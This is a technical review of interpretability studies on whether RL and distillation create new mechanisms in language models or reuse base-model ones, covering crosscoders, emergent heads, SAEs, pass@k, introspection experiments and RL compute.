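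In evaluation problems, the model applies a series of steps to a known number. In inversion problems, it has to find an unknown starting number from the result. Forward reasoning follows the steps in order and suits evaluation problems, while backward reasoning undoes them from the end and suits inversion problems. For example, if adding 3 and then 1 to x gives 3, backward reasoning computes 3 − 1 = 2 and then 2 − 3 = −1, which wraps around to 10. Either method can in principle solve both kinds of problem.

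Krishnamurthy and colleagues used SFT to teach one model only forward reasoning, one only backward reasoning, and one a random mixture. These examples had 2 to 5 steps. They then trained each model with GRPO, which rewarded only correct answers. All the accuracies below are for problems with 6 to 9 steps:

| Strategies taught by SFT | Problems | Before RL | After RL on 2–5 steps | After RL on 6–9 steps |
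|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | Evaluation | 97.1% | 91.7% | 99.3% |
| Forward | Inversion | 10.7% | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Backward | Evaluation | 11.9% | 10.1% | 11.6% |
| Backward | Inversion | 38.9% | 25.6% | 96.0% |
| Both | Evaluation | 64.3% | 91.5% | 97.1% |
| Both | Inversion | 27.1% | 32.2% | 94.1% |

In only about 40 training steps, the model with both strategies learned to use forward reasoning for evaluation and backward reasoning for inversion. Krishnamurthy and colleagues call this strategy selection, and the two models with one strategy could not do it.

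The arithmetic of GRPO shows why. At the start, the mixed model picks a strategy more or less at random. On inversion problems, suppose that its backward attempts succeed 38.9 per cent of the time and its forward attempts 10.7 per cent, like those of the models with one strategy. Its average reward is then

$$\frac{0.389 + 0.107}{2} = 0.248,$$

close to the 27.1 per cent it actually scored. Relative to this average, backward attempts earn +0.141 and forward attempts −0.141, so training makes backward reasoning more likely on inversion problems. The forward-only model produces no backward attempts, so there is nothing for the reward to favour. Selection therefore needs the useful strategy to appear in the model's own samples, which usually means that it appeared in pretraining or SFT data.

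Selection can also make a behaviour more common without changing how it works. When 90 per cent of the RL problems were evaluation problems, about 90 per cent of the mixed model's answers used forward reasoning. Selection could also explain why backtracking becomes more common during RL, if backtracking was already available and suited the problems.

The second effect, strategy improvement, appears in the backward-only model. Its accuracy on inversion rose from 38.9 to 96.0 per cent, although it had no other strategy to choose. The improvement required RL problems harder than the SFT examples. Training on problems with 2 to 5 steps made the model slightly worse on longer ones.

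Krishnamurthy and colleagues describe selection as the larger source of gains, but the table suggests that improvement in carrying out the strategies mattered about as much. If the mixed model had only learned to pick the right strategy, it should have scored about 97.1 per cent on evaluation and 38.9 per cent on inversion, for an average of 68. Its average actually rose from 46 to 96. By this estimate, selection added 22 points and improvement added 28, so the model learned more than when to use each strategy. The estimate assumes that the mixed model was initially as good at each strategy as the models that learned only one.

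RL taught models to solve chains of three to five linked problems if SFT had included chains of two, but it produced no improvement if the SFT data had no chains, even though the model could solve the separate parts. Krishnamurthy and colleagues acknowledge that this result is in tension with another study, which found that RL can teach models to combine separate skills.

The experiment covers what RL does with the strategies available at its start, but not which strategies pretraining supplies, because the researchers used SFT on 2,048 examples to introduce the strategies it started with. They also identified strategies only from the written solutions, not from the model's internals, so RL may have strengthened the backward-only model's old circuit for undoing steps or formed a new one that produces the same kind of text.

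### Features after RL and SFT on the same problems

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, did look inside. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on 47,000 mathematics problems, once with GRPO and once with SFT on correct solutions from a larger Qwen3 model. They then tested the models on mathematics and on subjects that the training hadn't covered:

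| Model | Competition mathematics (MATH500) | Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | Science (SciQ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 26.0% | 20.1% | 78.5% |
| After SFT | 68.4% | 19.6% | 51.8% |
| After RL | 77.0% | 50.5% | 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.0% | 77.6% | 86.9% |
| After SFT | 69.2% | 30.1% | 79.4% |
| After RL | 71.4% | 76.1% | 90.7% |

Both methods helped with mathematics, but SFT often damaged other abilities. The 4-billion-parameter model's large gain in common sense after RL may come from learning to answer in the required form, because the base model scored 20 per cent, which is what guessing among five options would give.

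Shi and colleagues trained crosscoders on the middle layer to compare the models' features. Some crosscoders compared one trained model with its base, and another covered the base, SFT and RL models together, with one decoder vector per model for each latent. Their attribution score is one model's share of the total length of a latent's three vectors, so a latent that all three models use equally scores one third for each. Most features were shared, but SFT produced many latents that belonged almost entirely to the SFT model, while RL produced few that were specific to the RL model. They found the same contrast when they started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

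The crosscoders used the L1 penalty that can create false exclusive latents, so the SFT latents may include old features that became stronger or acquired new triggers. The comparison between SFT and RL is more reliable than either count alone, since both models went through the same procedure. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because SFT also used a learning rate fifty times as high. In experiments by Jain and colleagues, changing the learning rate alone changed how deeply fine-tuning altered the models. Half of the crosscoders' training text was also solutions by DeepSeek-R1, which may resemble the SFT model's output more than the RL model's.

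Shi and colleagues also report that the most distinctive SFT features appear early and remain, while those of RL keep changing. They trained a separate crosscoder at each of five checkpoints and compared the 50 latents most specific to the trained model. For SFT, many of the same latents stayed in the top 50, but for RL there was almost no overlap between neighbouring checkpoints until late in training. This turnover may be due more to the crosscoders than to RL. Shi and colleagues note that latents with the same number in separately trained crosscoders need not represent the same thing. Small random differences could also reorder the top 50, since few RL latents were strongly specific.

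They then searched for features that explain why RL helps outside mathematics. For each of five tasks, they took questions that the base model got wrong and the RL model got right, and looked for latents that were more active in the RL model. The five tasks shared 50 such latents in the 4-billion-parameter model and 16 in the 7-billion-parameter model. Setting these latents to zero made the RL models fail on 14 to 46 per cent of the selected questions. Setting them to a high value in the base models made those models answer 13 to 56 per cent correctly.

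If the base model's later layers respond usefully to these features, RL needs to change little downstream, in contrast to the distilled model in the backtracking study. But the selection of questions may make the intervention look more effective than it is. The base model starts with every answer wrong, so almost any disturbance that changes its answers will correct some of them. Random guessing among four options would correct 25 per cent, and several of the reported gains are close to that or below it. Likewise, the RL model starts with every answer right, so its accuracy can only fall. Shi and colleagues do not compare the chosen latents with randomly chosen ones, which would show how much of the effect is specific to the chosen latents.

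### What this says about RL and distillation

There is reasonable evidence that RL applied directly to a base model relies heavily on what the model can already do. The hybrids, the arithmetic experiment and the crosscoders all support this, and their weaknesses differ. Minder and colleagues also found few new features, if any, when they compared a distilled model before and after RL.

This suggests that an explanation of how the base model carries out a step is more likely to survive RL than an explanation of when it does so. As with any reused mechanism, interventions on the mechanism could still work while a monitor that relies on its old triggers raises false alarms. Even an explanation of how the model carries out a step needs retesting if RL has made the model much better at that step, as it did with backward reasoning.

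Distillation seems to change more, but the evidence doesn't establish that it installs new mechanisms. Ward and colleagues found that a distilled model uses a representation already present in its base model, but that the representation has a new effect. Neither "learning when to use a mechanism" nor "learning how to perform it" describes this result well.

It is also unclear whether the difference comes from the training method or the training text. A direct test would use SFT to train a base model on solutions written by its RL-trained version. If a hybrid recovered as much of the gap for this SFT model as for the RL model, the important factor would be how closely the training text resembles the base model's own output. Shenfeld and colleagues found that SFT on an RL model's outputs caused no more forgetting than RL itself, which makes this outcome plausible.

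Many current models are trained with both SFT and RL. Olmo 3, for example, had SFT on worked reasoning before its RL. Venhoff and colleagues tested nine pairs of models, and QwQ-32B is the closest of these to models like Olmo 3, so its 20 per cent is a better guide to them than the 76 per cent for models trained by RL alone.

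## Mechanisms that post-training may create

Venhoff and colleagues' hybrid for QwQ-32B is incomplete, so QwQ-32B may have mechanisms that the base model lacks. Showing that training created such a mechanism would require separate evidence.

### What would show that a mechanism is new

Three tests bear on the question, and an old mechanism can pass any one of them:

| Test | Expected result for a new mechanism | How an old mechanism could give the same result |
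|---|---|---|
| Look for it in the base model | Its heads or directions show no comparable activity on any text | The search used the wrong prompts, layer or dictionary |
| Steer the base model | Adding its direction does not produce the behaviour | The mechanism needs several inputs at once, or activity over many tokens |
| Ablate it after training | The behaviour disappears, while ablating similar components has little effect | Old mechanisms can be necessary too |

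Suppose a reasoning model lists the contents of every box before it answers, then uses head 3 of layer 20 to copy the right object from the list. Ablating this head ruins the reasoning model's answers, but in the base model the head does nothing on box questions. The head may look new only because the base model never writes such a list, which leaves the head nothing to copy. A researcher can test this by giving the base model the reasoning model's list. If head 3 then copies the right object, the copying mechanism existed before post-training, and training only taught the model to write the list.

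Finding a mechanism in the base model shows that post-training did not create it, but a failed search is weaker evidence that post-training did, because the search may have missed the prompts that activate the mechanism. A head that stays inactive on 100 randomly chosen prompts could still be active on up to about 3 per cent of such prompts (at 95 per cent confidence), and on any share of prompts of another kind. The evidence that Gemma's chat-only latents are new has the same weakness.

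Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) show in *Latent Introspection* that a model can seem to lack an ability if it is judged only by its answers to one prompt. They added a vector for a concept to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's activations on an earlier part of a conversation, then asked the model whether it detected an injected concept. It detected the injection in 0.3 per cent of trials. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, detection rose to 39.9 per cent, while false positives rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Even with the original prompt, they found a signal of the injection using the logit lens, which converts the residual stream at an intermediate layer into token scores, but the signal faded in the final layers.

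Whether a mechanism is new is also a matter of degree. Training changes weights in small steps, so most mechanisms probably develop from a weak precursor in the base model. Calling a mechanism new is useful if it means that the precursor is too weak to affect the base model's behaviour, which researchers can test. It also matters which part is new, since training may connect two existing components that had never interacted.

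### Attention heads that emerge during reasoning training

In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) did the circuit analysis that found many new heads under SFT and few under GRPO. They extracted circuits for competition mathematics with EAP-IG, which compares a clean prompt with a corrupted one. For a reasoning model, the clean prompt included the opening of a typical reasoning answer, such as "Okay, so I have this problem", and the corrupted prompt included the opening of a baseline model's answer, such as "We'll use Python to help us". For the baseline model, they swapped the openings. They call a head emergent if it is in the trained model's circuit but not in the baseline's.

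Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct on a large set of mathematics problems and extracted a circuit every 100 steps. Under SFT, emergent attention heads accumulated, mostly in the middle and late layers. About half appeared within the first 100 steps, and most remained until the end. Under GRPO, fewer heads emerged, and they appeared and disappeared during training. The number of new heads rose and fell with the reward, and the final set was small and had little overlap with the SFT heads. Park and colleagues describe GRPO as a search that activates heads, evaluates them and prunes those that don't help.

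However, GRPO only adjusts the weights according to the reward and does not evaluate individual heads. Some of the turnover could also be noise in the circuit search. The contrast with SFT depends on the model. In Llama-3.2-1B, GRPO activated many more heads after step 500, in a pattern closer to that of SFT. In the main Qwen comparison, SFT used a learning rate 40 times as high as GRPO's.

A more basic problem is that the two circuits come from different prompts. A head that helps continue "Okay, so I have this problem" may exist in the baseline model but have no role in continuing "We'll use Python". This effect can be large. When Park and colleagues turned off Qwen3-8B's written reasoning, using a setting that changes no weights, many additional heads entered the circuit. By the same definition, these heads would count as emergent, although no training had taken place.

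The choice of baseline adds to the difficulty. Park and colleagues compare the distilled DeepSeek models with Qwen2.5-Math Instruct models, but DeepSeek built its distilled models from the Qwen2.5-Math base models. A head that is missing from the Instruct model's circuit could have been active in the base model that both were trained from.

### Whether the emergent heads are necessary

To test the heads' causal role, Park and colleagues set the outputs of about 5 to 10 heads to zero in each distilled model. They did the same with heads found only in the baseline's circuit and with heads from a circuit for trivia questions. AMC, like AIME, is a mathematics competition, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions:

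| Model and heads ablated | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, none | 30.0% | 26.6% | 18.6% | 66.2% |
| 1.5B, emergent reasoning heads | 26.6% | 16.6% | 17.1% | 59.0% |
| 1.5B, baseline heads | 30.0% | 23.3% | 12.1% | 53.0% |
| 1.5B, trivia heads | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 7B, none | 40.0% | 43.3% | 35.3% | 81.9% |
| 7B, emergent reasoning heads | 53.3% | 46.6% | 35.8% | 78.3% |
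| 7B, baseline heads | 53.3% | 43.3% | 37.3% | 83.1% |
| 7B, trivia heads | 50.0% | 50.0% | 34.3% | 79.5% |

Park and colleagues cite the fall from 30.0 to 26.6 per cent on AIME 2024 as evidence that the emergent heads matter. AIME has 30 problems, so the smaller model solved eight instead of nine. The scores correspond to whole numbers of problems, which suggests one attempt per problem. If so, chance alone could produce a standard deviation of up to about 8 percentage points in each score. Chance could also explain the larger fall on AIME 2025, from eight problems to five. On GPQA and AMC, ablating the baseline heads lowered scores more than ablating the emergent ones.

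In the 7-billion-parameter model, ablating the emergent heads raised the AIME 2024 score from 12 problems to 16. The score rose by three or four problems whichever group of heads Park and colleagues removed, even the trivia heads, so the unablated model may just have had an unlucky run. They suggest that some emergent heads may confuse the model. Under either explanation, these results give no evidence that the larger model needs its emergent heads.

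The heads that emerged under SFT look more important. Ablating about ten of them sharply lowered every benchmark score, often to near zero. But ablating the trivia heads had the same effect in the smaller distilled model, so some heads are necessary for almost anything the model does. Ablating ten randomly chosen heads from the same layers would help to show whether the SFT heads matter more than others in those layers.

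Scaling the heads gave equally ambiguous results. Park and colleagues took the heads that had emerged after 100 steps of GRPO on grade-school maths and changed how active they were in the baseline model. Multiplying their activity by 1.3 raised the model's score on the MATH benchmark from 56 to 60, and halving it raised the score to 63. Halving also cut the AIME 2024 score from 13.3 to 3.3 per cent, or from four problems solved to one. The heads evidently affect the output, but it's hard to infer what they do when increasing and decreasing their activity both raise the MATH score.

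### One dictionary for every reinforcement learning checkpoint

A fixed dictionary avoids some of these problems because it applies the same features to every checkpoint. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, call their version Fixed-SAE Track. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on mathematics and saved 13 checkpoints over 600 steps. They then trained one SAE on the pooled activations of all the checkpoints, including the starting model. The dictionary may therefore include features that appear only late in training, which a base model's SAE would lack.

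For each feature f, they define drift as the change in its mean activation between the start and the final step T:

$$\Delta_f = \bar a_f(T) - \bar a_f(0)$$

A feature that RL had created would have a mean activation near zero at the start and a large positive drift.

Most of the drift was in about ten features, and the largest drift in layer 27, near the output, was more than four times the largest in layer 6. RL mostly changed how the model laid out its solutions. It strengthened features that are active on arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks, and the symbols that mark mathematical notation, and weakened features that are active on connecting text and on the people, objects and units in a problem.

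The reward required a correct answer in a particular format, so Du, Tang and colleagues used two measures of accuracy. Strict accuracy requires the right answer in that format, and lenient accuracy requires only the right answer. They then added the directions of the strengthened features to the starting model:

| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Answers in the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
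| Starting model | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Starting model, steered | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After RL | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Steering matched RL on strict accuracy. On lenient accuracy, RL itself gained only 3.3 points, and all three confidence intervals overlap. The starting model could already solve most of the problems that RL appeared to teach it to solve, but it didn't put its answers where the grader checked.

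Du, Tang and colleagues write in their abstract that steering recovers around 80 per cent of RL's performance gain, and infer that RL mainly elicits existing abilities. Their results do not show how they arrived at this figure. In their table, steering recovers 114 per cent of RL's gain in strict accuracy, and RL's gain in lenient accuracy is too small for a meaningful percentage. The experiment therefore supports the narrower claim that steering can reproduce a short RL run's effect on formatting.

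Du, Tang and colleagues traced an early plateau to a falling learning rate, then continued training from that point for 2,000 steps at a constant rate. Lenient accuracy reached 40.8 per cent, compared with 30.0 per cent for the starting model, and 98 per cent of answers had the right format. They describe this as a modest improvement in reasoning. They did not repeat the steering test on the longer run, so the formatting features may not explain the extra gain.

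### Whether the fixed dictionary could find a new feature

The abstract also mentions a synthetic benchmark with new features known in advance. That would be the right way to check the method, but the paper reports no results from it. Without such a check, finding no new features among those with the largest drift is weak evidence that RL created none.

The method could miss features that post-training created, for three reasons. The dictionary leaves about 52 per cent of the variance in the activations unexplained, and a new feature could be in that part. Du, Tang and colleagues measured drift at the last token of the prompt, so they could miss a feature that becomes active only while the model writes a solution. The starting model was already an Instruct model, so the comparison can't show what earlier post-training created.

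The three tests for novelty can give conflicting results for the same set of features. Du, Tang and colleagues selected a small set, R, that seemed to be involved in arithmetic. Ablating R after RL lowered lenient accuracy on grade-school maths from 35.8 to 24.2 per cent, while ablating a set of formatting features changed it by less than one point. R is therefore necessary for the model's full accuracy. Holding R at a fixed level in the starting model, the best of the steering attempts, gained only 6 points, compared with about 34 from RL. By these two tests, R looks like a new mechanism.

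Yet R was active in the starting model. Its features were selected partly because they were strongly active in that model's rare correct solutions. Activity in R faded as the starting model wrote a solution but continued in the RL model. Du, Tang and colleagues conclude that the computation has to sustain itself and that a constant vector can't replace it. So the failure of steering is not enough to show that a mechanism is new.

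Worked examples in the prompt were much more effective than steering. A few examples raised the starting model's accuracy on grade-school maths from 39.6 to 74.8 per cent, close to the 76.0 per cent that the RL model reached without examples. On harder problems, they raised it only from 36.0 to 45.2 per cent, compared with 61.4 per cent after RL. Researchers looking for an ability in a base model should therefore test it with worked examples, but even then there may be a gap that new mechanisms could help explain.

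### The pass@k dispute

Another way to search the base model is to sample many answers to each problem. Du, Tang and colleagues found 29 grade-school maths problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it gave its most likely answer but got right after RL. When they sampled 64 answers to each problem from the base model, it solved all 29 at least once.

This measure is called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is

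$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

Suppose there are two problems, and RL makes the model much better at problem A but unable to solve problem B:

| Model | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 20% | 1% | 10.5% | 96% |
| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The RL model is far better with one attempt and far worse with 256.

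*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in real models. RL models beat their base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark tested once the number of attempts, k, reached the tens or hundreds. On one benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128.

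Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest grade-school problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25, and the RL model for 23 of 25. The pattern also appeared in programming, where a solution must pass a set of tests. They conclude that current RL cannot exceed the limit set by the base model, but distillation can.

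Later studies disagree about whether RL can raise this limit. Hu and colleagues cite a study of prolonged RL in which trained models produced solutions absent from the base model. They suggest that RL can extend what a model can do if earlier SFT has taught it the basic skills. Controlled experiments on synthetic tasks support this. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), a trillion-parameter model went straight from pretraining to RL. Its pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while its pass@1 kept rising.

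*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) explains how an average can hide such gains. After RL, the model could solve some new problems within 256 attempts, but as training continued it lost the ability to solve more and more others. If a model gains 10 problems and loses 15, its total falls by 5, which hides the 10 it gained. Updates from problems with no correct answer in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's, while updates from easier problems could lower pass@256.

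By contrast, *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that ordinary RL mainly reweights solutions the model already samples. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) notes that RL has nothing to reinforce when every attempt at a problem fails, and proposes a curriculum to get around this. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, cites a formal proof that this kind of RL can't progress if the base model never produces a correct answer.

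The proof matters less in practice because a language model normally gives every possible answer some probability, however small. Whether RL finds a solution then depends on how many attempts training allows. Suppose a base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average. A test with 256 attempts has a 23 per cent chance of finding a solution, while training that returns to the problem 100 times, with 16 attempts each time, has an 80 per cent chance. RL can therefore reinforce a solution that the test missed.

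### Why solved problems do not identify mechanisms

Even a settled answer about pass@k would leave open whether RL creates mechanisms. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the base model gets each step right 70 per cent of the time. Its chance of a fully correct solution is

$$0.7^{20} \approx 0.0008,$$

which gives a pass@256 of about 18 per cent. If RL raises the success rate per step to 95 per cent, the chance of a correct solution becomes 36 per cent, and the model is almost certain to succeed within 256 attempts. The problem has moved from mostly unsolved to solved, but the model may be using the same mechanism for each step, only more reliably. It may also have a new and more reliable circuit. The scores would be identical.

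Even when the base model can already solve a problem, the RL model may solve it by a different method, for example when the base model succeeds once in 256 attempts and the RL model succeeds every time. Yue and colleagues also found that the base model gives reasonably high probability to the RL model's solutions. This is evidence about the text the base model can produce, but two models can produce the same text through different computations, as the letter-counting models do.

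Pass@k is therefore most useful as a screen. If the base model often succeeds within a few dozen attempts, its successful attempts are a good place to look for the supposedly new mechanism. If it never succeeds, researchers have no successful attempts to study, but the base model may still have the mechanism.

### Latent policy states

Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, look inside models as they write solutions and ask whether training changes how the computation unfolds. They record the residual stream at the end of each sentence and compress it into a short vector z. They then fit a statistical model in which the solution is always in one of a few hidden states, s, and each state has its own rule for the next vector:

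$$z_{t+1} = A_{s_t} z_t + b_{s_t} + \text{noise}$$

Another set of fitted probabilities describes how the solution moves between states, which might correspond to setting up a problem or checking an answer.

They compared three base models with their distilled versions, and Qwen2.5-32B with QwQ-32B. Each cell gives the base model first and the reasoning model second:

| Models | States in effective use | Chance of staying in the same state | Departure from random switching |
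|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 4.60, 4.65 | 0.70, 0.82 | 0.48, 0.60 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 2.60, 5.30 | 0.78, 0.79 | 0.39, 0.61 |
| Qwen 14B | 3.00, 5.80 | 0.78, 0.77 | 0.43, 0.58 |
| Qwen 32B | 5.25, 5.59 | 0.74, 0.79 | 0.55, 0.60 |

The most consistent result, shown in the last column, is that the current state predicts the next one better in every reasoning model than in its base model. Despite the paper's title, persistence rose clearly only in Llama, and perhaps in the largest Qwen pair.

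Harrasse and colleagues fitted the states separately for each model, so, like latents from separate SAEs, they are hard to match between models. This makes it hard to tell whether having more states in effective use after training means that training created some. Each model also wrote its own solutions, and reasoning models write in more distinct stages, so the states could partly describe the text. The difference in the number of states remained when the team used only problems that both models solved, which rules out correctness as the cause but not style. Running the base model on the reasoning model's solutions would help separate a change in the text from a change in the computation.

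The causal evidence is mixed. Shuffling the state labels made the fitted equations worse at predicting the next vector. This shows that the states describe the activations, but the test did not intervene in the language model. In a stronger test, the team shifted the base model's residual stream towards the reasoning model's pattern of transitions, and the base model did better on hard problems that it had consistently failed. Since its weights were unchanged, its later layers must already respond usefully to the pattern. As with Shi and colleagues' selected questions, choosing problems that the base model always failed may exaggerate the effect.

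Harrasse and colleagues suggest that rewarding complete solutions favours a model that keeps to one strategy for several sentences, and so stabilises structure that already exists in the base model. They do not claim that the states are wholly new. Their four pairs cannot isolate the effect of RL, because three of the reasoning models were distilled and the fourth, QwQ-32B, was trained with both SFT and RL.

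### Detecting injected concepts

A stronger candidate for a new mechanism is a model's ability to notice changes to its own activations. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) introduced a test of this ability on Anthropic's Claude models. A researcher adds a vector for a concept such as "bread" to the residual stream and asks the model whether it detects an injected thought. The best models detected and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials, with almost no false positives. The study also tested base models, but did not determine whether differences between the chat models came from pretraining or post-training.

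*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) examines when the ability appears. The base version of Gemma 3 27B claimed to detect an injection in about 40 per cent of trials with one and 42 per cent of trials without one, so its answers didn't indicate whether an injection had happened. The paper also tests a checkpoint of OLMo-3.1-32B from every training stage. The base and SFT models often claimed to detect injections that hadn't happened. The DPO model was the first with almost no false positives and a moderate detection rate.

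They then trained the SFT checkpoint further in several ways, using 5,000 preference pairs. The score is the detection rate minus the false positive rate:

| Training | Score, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None (the SFT checkpoint) | −11.5 |
| SFT on the preferred answers | −13.5 |
| DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO with the preferences shuffled | +0.6 |
| DPO with the preferences reversed | −21.8 |
| DPO on the base model, without SFT | +8.4 |

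Only DPO produced useful detection, even though the SFT run started from the same checkpoint and used the preferred answers. This comparison is unusually good evidence about the effect of a training method. No particular subject in the data was necessary for detection, and training on any one subject produced some detection.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also uses transcoders, sparse dictionaries that describe what an MLP computes, to trace a circuit in the Gemma chat model. "Gate" features, the most important of which is in layer 45 of 62, push the model to answer "No" and are most active when no concept is injected. An injected concept activates many "evidence carriers" in earlier layers, which suppress the gates and allow the model to answer "Yes". Some carriers respond to particular subjects, such as geology when the concept is granite.

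The circuit does well on the necessity test. Restoring the gates to their values without an injection reduced detection from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent, while ablating features that promote "Yes" made no meaningful difference. Copying the suppressed gate values into runs without an injection made the model claim a detection in up to 25 per cent of them, so the gates are also partly sufficient.

The evidence that base models lack the circuit is less clear. According to the abstract, the circuit is absent in base models. In the main analysis, however, the base model lacks the response of two gates, but the response of the leading gate is only "substantially weaker". Many of the evidence carriers probably predate post-training, since a base model also needs features for geology. Post-training may add a reliable default of answering "No" and the connections that let unusual activity override it. That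 would still be a new mechanism, though built largely from existing components.

The base model could also have some ability to detect injections that the measured rate misses. A judge model counted incoherent answers as failures to detect, and strong injections can make answers incoherent. Suppose a base model says "Yes" in 42 per cent of trials without an injection. If an injection raises that to 50 per cent but makes a fifth of the "Yes" answers incoherent, the measured detection rate is 40 per cent, below the rate without an injection, so the model appears to detect nothing. Post-training can also suppress reports of injections. Ablating the refusal direction in the Gemma chat model raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, although false positives also rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent.

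The researchers trained a single steering vector that, when added to the chat model, raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts outside the training set, without adding false positives. They infer that the vector mainly amplifies a mechanism the chat model already has. The remaining test is to train such a vector for the base model. If it produced reliable detection there through the same gates, it would be much more likely that DPO brings out an existing mechanism than that it creates one.

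## Whether persistence will hold as reinforcement learning compute approaches pretraining compute

Most of the evidence that mechanisms survive reasoning RL comes from short runs on small models. Developers now use much more compute for RL, and at least one reports that post-training took more compute than pretraining. If mechanisms have survived only because there was so little RL, findings from base models will become a less reliable guide to post-trained models with each generation.

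### What developers have reported

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's RL took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75 per cent of its pretraining compute. It also reports that RL compute rose more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to o3, and by a similar factor from xAI's Grok-3 to Grok-4. These growth rates don't show how RL compute compared with pretraining compute in any of the four models.

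The highest shares come from Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that Cursor scaled RL twentyfold on the same pretrained model, and that post-training used more compute than pretraining the base model had. *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that 85 per cent of the compute for that later model went into "additional training and RL".

These figures use different definitions, so the last column converts them to a common ratio:

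| Model | What the figure counts | Ratio to pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | RL, as a share of pretraining | 0.04 |
| Composer 1.5 | All post-training, compared with pretraining | Above 1 |
| Composer 2.5 | Additional training and RL, as a share of the total | About 5.7, if the other 15 per cent is the base model's pretraining |

The Composer 2.5 figure probably includes continued pretraining, which Cursor also used for Composer 2, so RL's share could be much lower than 85 per cent. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5, and a developer that gets its base model for free can spend most of its own budget on later training. Cursor is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, and RL's share of that model's compute may be smaller.

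### Why compute is a poor measure of internal change

RL spends much of its compute on producing attempts, which changes no weights. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, estimate the compute for a GRPO run as

$$C_{\text{RL}} = 2NT + 2NT + 6NT = 10NT$$

where N is the number of weights and T the number of tokens in all the prompts and attempts. The first term is for generating the attempts. The second is for running a frozen reference model over them, which some versions of GRPO use to penalise large departures from the starting model. Only the last term is for updating the weights. Pretraining costs 6N per token, all of it for updates.

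By this formula, 40 per cent of RL compute goes into steps that do not update the weights. Their share of GPU-hours can be quite different, because generation and training use the hardware differently. Khatri and colleagues, for example, assign some GPUs to generating attempts and others to training.

Even GRPO's update step can be wasted, because the model learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts fail. If a model solves a problem 10 per cent of the time and makes eight attempts, all eight fail in 43 per cent of cases (0.9⁸).

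The formula also gives a rough idea of how little RL the mechanistic studies involve. Du, Tang and colleagues tracked features over 600 steps of GRPO. Suppose that each step had 1,024 attempts of 1,000 tokens and that the base model had trained on 10 trillion tokens. RL compute would then be

$$\frac{10 \times 600 \times 1{,}024 \times 1{,}000}{6 \times 10^{13}} \approx 0.01\%$$

of pretraining compute, several hundred times below the share for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw strategy selection within about 40 steps. The finding that most of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's weights stayed the same is evidence from a larger share of RL, but it covers only the weights.

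The number and size of updates matter more to persistence than compute does. In one experiment, Shen and colleagues pretrained a 1-billion-parameter language model for 95,368 steps at a learning rate of 0.0004, then ran up to 3,000 steps of RL at 0.000001. The optimiser moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so a weight could move about 38 in pretraining and 0.003 in RL if every step went in the same direction. RL's maximum distance is less than 0.01 per cent of pretraining's, yet RL would have used about 8 per cent as much compute if every attempt had reached the maximum length. Real updates partly cancel out, so these distances are upper limits, but they show that weight change can be far out of proportion to compute.

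RL's share of compute can also rise because attempts get longer. If each attempt grows from 1,000 tokens to 100,000, RL compute rises a hundredfold even if the number of updates stays the same. The ratio of RL compute to pretraining compute is therefore a poor measure of how much RL changed a model.

### How much information the rewards carry

Another argument for persistence is that rewards carry too little information to rebuild a model. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compares the information in pretraining and RL. He did not write about mechanisms, but his numbers bear on whether RL could replace them.

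Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so each token of pretraining text supplies at most that much. By the later part of pretraining, the model can predict much of the text, and Ord estimates that a token supplies about 3 bits. A pass or fail at the end of an RL attempt supplies at most one bit. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

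This equals 1 bit at a success rate of 50 per cent, 0.47 bits at 10 per cent and 0.08 bits at 1 per cent. When the model nearly always fails a problem, another failure provides almost no information.

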